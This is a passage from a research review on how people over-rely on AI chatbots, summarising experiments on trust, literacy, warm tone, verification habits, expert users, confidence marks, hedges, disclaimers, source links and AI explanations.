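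Trust can also fall without people learning when to rely on a chatbot. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on health questions in which messages about the risks of AI lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. People who scored higher on a measure of AI literacy became more confident about when to rely on the chatbot. People who scored lower lost more trust but did not gain that confidence.

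### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In the experiment that included the plant biodiversity question, Yazan and colleagues measured participants' familiarity, literacy and trust. The 199 participants each answered six questions with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which gave three right answers and three wrong ones. They could also consult any other source, and a button below the chatbot opened ordinary Google results for the question.

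After each question, participants rated their confidence, their familiarity with the topic and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. At the end they rated their trust in chatbots and how well they knew seven terms, including "hallucination", "token" and "prompt". Yazan and colleagues used the term ratings to measure chatbot literacy.

The table shows how the odds of each outcome changed when a rating was one standard deviation higher and the others stayed the same. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and a value below 1 means they fell.

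| Rating | Choosing the right option when the chatbot was right | Choosing the right option when the chatbot was wrong | Following a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot literacy | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |
| Confidence in one's answer | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

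Like people who trusted the chatbot more, people who felt familiar with the topic followed more of its answers, right or wrong. But people with higher literacy did better when the chatbot was wrong, and not clearly worse when it was right.

Yazan and colleagues therefore call literacy a protective factor against over-reliance, but the last column gives that claim little support, because more literate people weren't significantly less likely to follow a wrong answer. They may have been better at finding the right option after rejecting the chatbot's, which is a useful skill but a different one from noticing errors. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of seven terms are also an indirect measure of whether they know how chatbots fail.

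The familiarity result doesn't mean that subject knowledge is harmful. Average familiarity was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 7 on every question, so the comparison is mostly between people who felt they knew nothing about a topic and people who felt they knew a little. Nobody tested what they actually knew. A vague memory that elephants recognize themselves in mirrors could make a wrong answer sound right, but an expert on animal cognition would know the subject in more detail.

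Frequent chatbot users rated themselves higher on both literacy (a correlation of 0.41) and trust (0.33). One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". Yazan and colleagues left frequency of use out of their models, so they didn't estimate its overall effect. If frequent use affects people's choices only through trust and literacy, their figures imply that the two effects nearly cancel out when the chatbot is wrong, and frequent users would choose the right option about as often as everyone else.

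Experience may help more when it includes seeing the AI fail. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use AI to draft clinical notes, those who had seen more errors reported checking more of the text, and those who trusted the AI more reported checking less. On average, respondents said they checked 70% of the text. The survey can't show whether they chose to skip the parts less likely to contain errors or skipped text without considering the risk.

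### A warm tone and extra trust

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm chatbot, which opened each answer with "Amazing question!", doubled the odds that people followed a wrong answer, about the same effect as a one-standard-deviation increase in trust. Only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to believe it, and four of those seven saw the warmth as a reason to doubt it.

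In the fitted models, a typical participant follows a wrong answer about 35% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 53% with the warm one, and rejects a right answer about 25% and 15% of the time, respectively. The difference in rejecting right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. In signal detection terms, sensitivity hardly changes (1.1 and 1.0), while the criterion for rejecting an answer rises from about 0.2 to 0.6. The warm tone seems to have made people more willing to agree without making them much worse at telling wrong answers from right ones.

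### Checking as a habit

The browser extension showed that 82 people opened at least one ordinary website for every question, 63 never opened one, and only 54 opened one for some questions but not others. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions. Some of them may have checked with another AI tool, but many were probably less selective than they thought.

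The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people opened a website. Differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors in the statistical model, and differences between questions accounted for none. Trust was the strongest predictor. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher had 93% lower odds of opening a website and nearly three times the odds of sending the chatbot another message. People with high trust who wanted to check an answer therefore tended to ask the chatbot again.

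Literacy didn't significantly predict whether people checked the chatbot's answers, but their odds of opening a website were 50% higher when they believed a question was hard for the chatbot. Almost nobody used the links in the chatbot's answers, and those links accounted for 1% of the ordinary pages people visited.

The participants may have checked more than most users would. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, and those willing to install tracking software for a study may also be unusually willing to follow instructions. The search button beside every question was also a reminder to check.

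### Why opening more pages didn't help

People who opened more ordinary websites weren't more accurate, and they followed wrong answers about as often as people who opened fewer. The questions help explain why:

- For the biodiversity question, Wikipedia's entry on megadiverse countries listed Venezuela, the chatbot's wrong answer, above Colombia.
- Another question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 experiment with Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources call the elephants first. Wikipedia and some Reddit posts support a third answer, magpies.
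- Participants did worst on the year in which a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000, which was the chatbot's wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues counted only France's recognition in 2009, because Estonia hadn't framed its law in terms of a basic human right.

The study's design partly caused this. The researchers took all the wrong options from search results and used the most common misleading one as the chatbot's wrong answer. A participant who looked up plant biodiversity could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot. Someone who read about Estonia might have understood the history correctly and still been marked wrong.

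Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources. That works when sources contain different errors, but here the websites and the chatbot often had the same one. If 60% of pages repeat the chatbot's error, someone who opens one page and stops if it matches will miss the error 60% of the time and probably feel surer than before. Search results did help people in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, where most searches returned a correct answer.

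Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting a second AI tool instead, since people who did so were more accurate overall. The evidence for this is weak. The benefit was significant only when the first chatbot was right, so a second AI may have helped people trust correct answers more than it helped them spot wrong ones. People who tended to use other AI tools also did no better on the questions where they used them more than usual, so their higher accuracy may be due to other differences between them and people who didn't use those tools.

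### Doctors who had learned to question AI

The evidence above doesn't show what happens when the user knows the subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest trial with professionals. The trial recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

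Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) recommendations along with the usual medical references. Half of the doctors saw the recommendations unchanged. For the rest, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

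Doctors given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed ones. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Those averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors who got flawed recommendations correctly diagnosed about 62% of the flawed cases, or about 54% using the adjusted difference that Qazi and colleagues report. That means they made several times as many mistakes on these cases as doctors who got good advice.

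The trial shows that a substantial problem remained even among doctors trained in using AI. It doesn't show that the training failed, because there was no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have missed more. There was also no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

Doctors can also trust AI text whose errors they miss. In Biro and colleagues' experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, according to PCMed Project.

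### How much experience protects

An experiment with radiologists comes closer to isolating the effect of subject knowledge, because it compared three levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

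| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, radiologists with different levels of experience rated the mammograms almost equally accurately. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half of the time. Some of those mammograms may have been hard to rate even without a suggestion, so the suggestions didn't necessarily cause every mistake.

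Like the warning lights in control rooms, the AI in this experiment offered no prose, so fluent wording can't explain why radiologists followed it.

Good AI advice can hide differences in expertise in the same way. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first alone and then with a model's suggestions. Working alone, the blood specialists did significantly better than the others. After everyone saw the suggestions, the levels no longer differed significantly, although with seven doctors at each level the study could have missed some differences. A hospital that looked only at results with good advice might conclude that it needs fewer specialists, even though it would still need them when the AI was wrong.

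### Law students and their better drafts

Trials in law have used students, so they provide less evidence about experts. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues had upper-level students complete six legal tasks with a tool that retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. But according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), o1-preview also introduced hallucinations, while work done with the retrieval tool contained about as many as work done without AI. The students using o1-preview therefore handed in some of its errors despite their legal training.

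Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a later trial by some of the same researchers, in which about 100 students used AI to revise their own legal memos. Weak drafts often got better, while some of the strong ones got worse, and the article suggests that AI had replaced careful thinking in those cases. But a student whose first draft was unusually good will tend to do somewhat worse the next time, with or without AI. Everyone used AI in this phase, so the trial can't separate that tendency from any effect of AI on stronger students.

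Knowing the law also helps less when someone can't look up the cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that litigants without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage in checking citations.

### Do experts need a reason to look?

One explanation for these results is that experts have the knowledge to catch an error but don't use it unless something prompts them to. Consistent with this, Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that only one of the ten scientists who judged answers about their own papers set out to check the citations.

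Programming offers a possible explanation for why experienced users miss errors. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and observed them writing security-related code with AI assistants. The engineers used to think about security as they wrote each part of a program, but when an assistant wrote the code, they tended to think about it only during review. For example, an engineer writing code to store a password has to decide how to protect it, but can overlook that question when reviewing finished code that already works.

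Evidence is mixed on whether reminders help experts catch errors. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study with 21 participants, found that developers put convenience before security, but that explicit security instructions could lead them to secure results. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task, manipulated ChatGPT to provide insecure advice, and tried security prompts, warnings and published guidelines. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on developers as showing that over-reliance persists even under explicit warnings.

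Perhaps the instructions worked in the smaller study because developers could pass them on to the assistant. A normal assistant will often store passwords securely when told to, so the developer doesn't have to notice any mistake, but when the assistant has been manipulated, the developer has to find the flaw.

Experienced programmers may not be worse off with AI, either. Biolo and colleagues expected AI to produce more "fake fixes", repairs that pass the visible tests but leave a security flaw. In a pilot, eight PhD students made two fake fixes in 16 repairs by hand and none in 16 with AI. The pilot was far too small to settle the question, and the researchers plan a larger experiment with 60 freelance developers.

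The radiologists' results are the main evidence against the idea that experts only need a reason to look in order to catch errors. They were already looking, because they had to rate each mammogram, and most still gave wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestion may have changed what they saw or made them doubt their own reading. Experience helped them without any reminder, just as the scientists noticed unaided when an answer misinterpreted their papers.

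A prompt to check one specific thing is therefore likely to help most when catching the error requires an easy, separate step that experts usually skip, such as looking up a citation. It should help less when experts have already examined the evidence and the AI's answer has swayed their judgment. To test this, researchers could have experts work on the same cases under three conditions: without AI, with a mix of right and wrong AI answers, and with that same mix plus the prompt.

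## Does marking doubtful passages or admitting uncertainty help?

An AI tool can show where it may be wrong, for example by coloring a doubtful number red or starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but". In experiments, colored marks helped people considerably when they fell on the errors, but little or not at all when they were based on a model's own estimates of where it might be wrong. Hedging led people to reject more wrong answers, but also some right ones. General notices that AI can make mistakes have helped least.

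### Where a confidence signal comes from

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort the ways of estimating a language model's confidence into three groups.

One way is to use the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If a word consists of several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of their probabilities. A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 then scores

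$$(0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8)^{1/3} \approx 0.71,$$

which makes its uncertainty about 29%.

Another way is to ask the model how confident it is, usually as a percentage. Researchers can also ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree in meaning. This method would have flagged the three different birthdays that a model gave Kalai and colleagues.

None of these methods measures truth directly. A word can have a low probability because several other words would have worked equally well, such as "opens", "begins" and "starts" in a sentence about a hunting season. If a model has learned a common mistake, it may give the mistake a high probability, report high confidence in it and repeat it every time.

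If a confidence signal is well calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. But Villavicencio and colleagues cite evidence that models' confidence estimates often stay too high even when the answer is wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can make token probabilities a less reliable guide to correctness.

Good calibration isn't enough to help users find errors, however. If an AI is right 91% of the time and labels every answer "91% confident", its labels are perfectly calibrated but don't show which answers are wrong. The labels would need to show lower confidence for wrong answers than for right ones.

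### Red numbers in a car search

After finding that people with an AI search tool accepted a wrong figure for cargo space, Spatharioti and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether colored marks would help. In it, 120 people used the same AI tool to compare three pairs of SUVs. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a number marked red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw those red marks and green marks on all the other numbers.

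All three groups did well on the first two pairs, which were easy. On the third pair, where the tool's first reply was often wrong, 26% of people who saw no marks chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green. The experiment was too small to show whether adding green helps.

With marks, people did better mainly because they asked follow-up questions. On the second pair of cars, 24 people with marks began by asking the tool for a complete comparison, and they sent 5 meaningful follow-up queries in total. On the third pair, 31 began this way and sent 15. Without marks, 19 people began this way on both pairs, and only 2 of them followed up on either.

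The setup made the marks unusually accurate. A hidden instruction gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the third pair. The numbers on the easy pairs were therefore mostly right and high in confidence, while the mistakes on the third pair tended to appear in red.

The experiment also made asking again unusually effective, because the model had the true measurements by the second query. In ordinary use, a person who asks the same tool again may well get the same mistake. The experiment shows that people respond to a well-placed mark, but the gain in accuracy is probably close to the best possible, and more than 40% of the people who saw marks still chose the wrong car.

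### Marks that are sometimes wrong

Marks can be useful even if most of them are false alarms. Suppose 9% of an AI's statements are wrong, and the tool flags 80% of the wrong statements and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 statements:

| | Wrong statements | Right statements | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 91 | 44% |
| Not flagged | 18 | 819 | 2% |

Only about 44% of the flags are correct, because accurate statements are so much more common than errors that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the flagged errors. A reader who rejected every flagged statement would judge 891 statements correctly, fewer than the 910 they would get right by accepting every statement.

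The flags are more useful as a guide to what to check. At a 9% error rate, the two-minute check in the earlier example was worthwhile if an error would waste more than 32 minutes of the reader's time. That threshold falls to about 6 minutes for flagged statements and rises to more than two hours for the rest. A reader who checks only the 163 flagged statements can find up to 72 of the 90 errors.

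Readers may instead start to ignore the flags because more than half are false alarms. Or they may assume that someone has checked the unflagged statements, and miss the remaining 18 errors more often than they would have without any flags.

### Marks in computer code

In an experiment with programmers, the effect of marking AI-written code depended heavily on what the marks measured. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short pieces of AI-written code to correct, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no marks, one had marks on the tokens to which the model had given a low probability, and one had marks on the parts a programmer would probably need to change.

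To make the third kind, Vasconcelos and colleagues had other programmers correct the same code, then marked every token that at least four out of six had changed. These marks covered about as much text as the probability marks, but different parts of it. One program converted numbers to base 7 and wrongly added a zero to every result. The marks based on programmers' changes highlighted only that zero, while the probability marks highlighted words such as "if" and "return", which were correct.

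| | No marks | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests that the corrected code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked tokens that programmers changed | n/a | 26% | 65% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the marks based on changes than with the probability marks. They were also faster than with no marks, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So few people took part that the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

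These better marks were based on corrections people had already made to the same code, which are rarely available in practice. A tool that had to predict changes in new code would make more mistakes. The marks also missed an error in the base-7 program. Deleting the zero was enough to make the program pass all the tests, but it would still have failed in one case the tests didn't cover.

### Realistic marks in medical answers

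Villavicencio and colleagues tested uncertainty marks without selecting answers on which the marks worked well. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with two possible answers, along with replies from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. Another saw each word shaded according to its probability. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with the model's stated uncertainty for each step, and a fourth saw a single number for the model's stated uncertainty about the whole reply. Everyone could open links or search the web.

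| Confidence information | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Each word | 57% | 11% | 65% |
| Each reasoning step | 52% | 18% | 65% |
| Whole reply | 55% | 23% | 62% |

None of the designs made people significantly more accurate. With shaded words, people agreed with the AI significantly more often overall, apparently both when it was right and when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was about the same as without marks (1.0 and 0.9), but their criterion for rejecting an answer rose from about 0.5 to 0.7. Perhaps when only a few words in a reply were dark, people assumed the rest were safe.

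People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked less than people who saw no marks. They opened links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. If so, they judged it no better than people who checked more. The questions were also hard to check. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

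These results are much less encouraging than those from the car search. The difference could come from the quality of the marks, the harder questions, or how easily people could find the truth once they looked. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary how well the marks match the errors while keeping everything else the same.

Another experiment, by Bo and colleagues, also found that highlighting can make people more cautious without improving their judgment. They gave 400 people logic problems and numerical estimation tasks, and tested highlighted words, a permanent disclaimer and advice that only implied the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that each method reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but that the methods generally did not improve people's decisions about when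 to rely on the AI.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge puts the warning in the answer itself, where readers are less likely to overlook it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. One group got no AI help. The others saw answers based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems").

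People without AI correctly answered 65% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 33% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Seeing the wrong answers thus lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points. On questions the AI got right, seeing its answers raised accuracy by about 11 points, from 78% to 89%. At those rates, seeing the AI's answers would improve accuracy overall if fewer than about one in four were wrong.

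People without AI searched the web for 93% of the questions, while people with unhedged AI answers did so for 19%. People with AI also took longer, averaging 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6 for those without it.

People who saw some first-person hedges were right 73% of the time overall, significantly more often than people who saw none, who were right 64% of the time. People who saw some impersonal hedges were right 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from either group. So the experiment supports first-person hedges but doesn't establish that they work better than impersonal ones.

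Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. They also compared people's responses to the two:

| Type of answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge on this answer | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge on this answer | 95% | 33% |
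| Impersonal group, hedge | 83% | 48% |

In both groups, a hedge led people to reject more wrong answers and more right ones. First-person hedges made people more suspicious of the hedged answer (the criterion fell from 0.8 to 0.6) but no better at telling whether it was wrong (sensitivity was about 1.3 with or without a hedge).

The group that saw first-person hedges also caught more errors in answers that had no hedge (44%) than the group that never saw hedges (33%), and it didn't reject more correct answers. Seeing an occasional "I'm not sure" may have made people more careful throughout, but this part of the analysis was exploratory.

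Whether a hedge improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If $q$ is the share of wrong answers, the effect of a randomly placed first-person hedge on that answer is, in percentage points,

$$8.4q - 3.0(1-q) = 11.4q - 3.0,$$

which is positive only when more than about 26% of answers are wrong. At a 9% error rate, the hedge would lower accuracy on the hedged answers by about 2 points. If the AI instead hedged 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, people would make about 0.3 more correct judgments per 100 answers. The gain is small because people still accept nearly half of the wrong answers that carry a hedge, but at least it is a gain.

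There is some evidence that expressing doubt in the right places helps. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Randomly placed hedges alone could not have produced this improvement.

Wording and setting matter too. *Rel-A.I* (2024) found that how often people rely on a phrase such as "I'm pretty sure it's" can vary by up to 20%, depending on the subject and their earlier experience of the AI. In its design guidance, Microsoft gives first-person hedges as an example of a measure against over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with users.

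Companies may also hesitate to use hedges that work. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future (2.9 out of 5) than people who saw none (3.3) or impersonal ones (3.4). One participant called the system "very non-committal". Some thought the AI was hedging to avoid responsibility for mistakes.

### What people think "confidence" means

Even a well-calibrated percentage can mislead people who don't know what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users and showed them labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

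One participant assumed that a very confident AI had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A high-confidence label on a wrong answer would remove her reason to check it. Another participant said he would probably stop using AI after such a mistake.

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one chatbot answer about gardening, arithmetic or medicine, which was either right or wrong. Some people also saw confidence information, given as a high or low label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. Others saw the answer with only source icons or with nothing added.

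In one experiment, giving people confidence and source information with a chatbot's answer had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy they found the chatbot. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were skeptical of medical answers whatever information came with them. The experiment measured opinions of a single answer, so it doesn't show how many errors people would catch over time.

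In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, also by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 59% said so for everyday questions. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer.

### General disclaimers

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is the easiest warning for a company to add. It is the same for every answer, so it can't show readers which ones to doubt. At best, it can make them more suspicious of every answer.

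A general warning about a chatbot's sources may not make people trust it less. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 people a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

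More than half of the participants wrongly answered a question about whether they had been told about the chatbot's sources, but excluding these participants didn't change the result much. The chatbot's information was correct, so a drop in credibility would have been unwarranted. The experiment shows that the notice hardly affected opinions, but not whether it would help anyone catch an error.

Blanchard and colleagues summarize two experiments on warning people that AI can be unreliable. Kıyak and colleagues randomly assigned medical students to see the standard ChatGPT warning or no warning, and the warning didn't change how they responded to the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues told people in advance why AI is an unreliable source. This lowered people's general trust in AI, but specific false claims written by AI still influenced them just as much.

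More specific warnings seem to work better. Cabrera and colleagues told people which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong, and this helped them spot its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. Such a warning can improve sensitivity because it gives people reason to doubt some answers more than others. But the company has to know where its AI fails and update the warning whenever the model changes.

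Blanchard and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots that speak for an organization, such as an airline's customer service or a hospital's medical assistant. Their paper is a review and includes no new experiment. They found very little research on such chatbots, so most of their evidence comes from the kinds of experiments described above. People might scrutinize an official chatbot less than ChatGPT because they expect the organization to have checked it, but nobody has established this.

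The review separates doubting an answer, checking it and deciding whether to rely on it, three steps that experiments often merge. By its classification, all 18 studies it lists examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. When a warning fails, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people ignored it, didn't bother to check, or checked and found nothing. These failures need different remedies, because a more prominent warning may help people who overlooked it but not people who checked and couldn't find the truth.

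A disclaimer may not protect the organization much either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

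## Do sources, explanations and prompts to check help?

People catch more wrong AI answers when they can easily compare them with good evidence. Explanations of why an answer is right often lead people to accept more answers, whether they are right or wrong. Prompts that make people stop and think have worked in some experiments and failed in others.

### An article, three passages or an explanation

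In the wildlife conservation experiment by Irons and colleagues, 162 people each judged 15 AI answers using the full article, the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, or an AI explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time for a correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
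| Miss rate (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates that follow from the first two. Let $m$ be the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, the share accepted, $A$, and the share judged correctly, $R$, are

$$A = 0.3m + 0.7(1-f), \qquad R = 0.3(1-m) + 0.7(1-f).$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers and leaves

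$$m = \frac{A - R + 0.3}{0.6}.$$

For the group with AI explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%, which fits the finding that the group did significantly worse than the others when the AI was wrong.

The groups had similar overall accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. Out of 100 answers, people with the full article would accept about 8 wrong answers and reject 6 right ones, for a total of 14 mistakes. People with passages would accept 6 wrong answers and reject 11 right ones, for a total of 17, and people with explanations would accept 18 wrong answers and reject only 1 right one, for a total of 19. Someone using the AI to build a medical dataset would probably prefer the passages, since rejecting a right answer only means looking it up again, while accepting a wrong one puts false data in the dataset.

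People had little reason to suspect that the explanations were misleading them. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgments, and people rated the explanations more useful than the full article.

Irons and colleagues excluded articles on which participants seemed not to have used the material, so these miss rates cover people who at least opened it. Most people who read an AI summary never open a source, so they don't get this help.

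### What the explanations changed

The three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with signal detection sensitivity of roughly 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. The criterion for rejecting an answer was 0.3 with the article, 0.1 with passages and 1.2 with explanations, so the explanations seem mainly to have made people more reluctant to reject answers.

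However, the people with explanations may not have judged the answers at all. Irons and colleagues told the AI that wrote the explanations to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Someone who just followed the explanations would reject those answers and hardly any right ones, which is roughly what this group did. The sensitivity of 1.8 may therefore partly reflect how well the AI could spot errors.

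Participants also had good reason to trust the explanations, because the instructions said that "a different AI will check the answer". They expected an independent check but usually got a defense of the answer. The experiment is therefore closer to a chatbot justifying its own answer, and it doesn't show how people would respond to an AI that tried to find errors.

The kind of answer also mattered. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as where a study took place, from answers that drew on more of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers.

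One of the longer, harder answers was the main finding of a project to protect capercaillie, a large grouse. Feeding the birds' predators had reduced the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%. In the version with the planted error, breeding success had risen by 35% and predator sightings had fallen by 70%. On these longer answers, people with the article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, who accepted far more answers than either of the other groups.

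People who saw only passages from an article accepted fewer of the longer answers than people who had the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that the people with passages preferred to reject answers they couldn't fully check. If an answer lists several threats, three paragraphs may not mention them all, so even a correct answer can look unsupported. For longer answers, a tool that shows passages should also let people open the whole source.

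### Explanations and links, separately and together

The participants who saw AI explanations had no source to consult, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations did harm or people just needed evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. People could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the internet themselves.

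| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed (miss rate) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The negative sensitivities mean that people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

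Links to sources helped people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, so they followed more right ones and more wrong ones. When people already had links, adding an explanation raised the share of wrong answers they failed to catch from 68% to 77%.

When answers came with links alone, people still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones, even though the links were more reliable than those in everyday use. The links came from the AI search tool Perplexity, and Kim and colleagues found that all the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

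The links also made people more confident in their own answers when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave no explanation, adding links raised average confidence on those questions from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. People were right somewhat more often with links, but those who were still wrong had less reason to doubt their answers.

### Links that nobody opens

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time and followed the wrong answer the other 63%. People were right 24% of the time when they had links but didn't open any, and 20% of the time when Theta provided none. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1). Opening a link may have helped, but people who open links may also be more careful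 in other ways.

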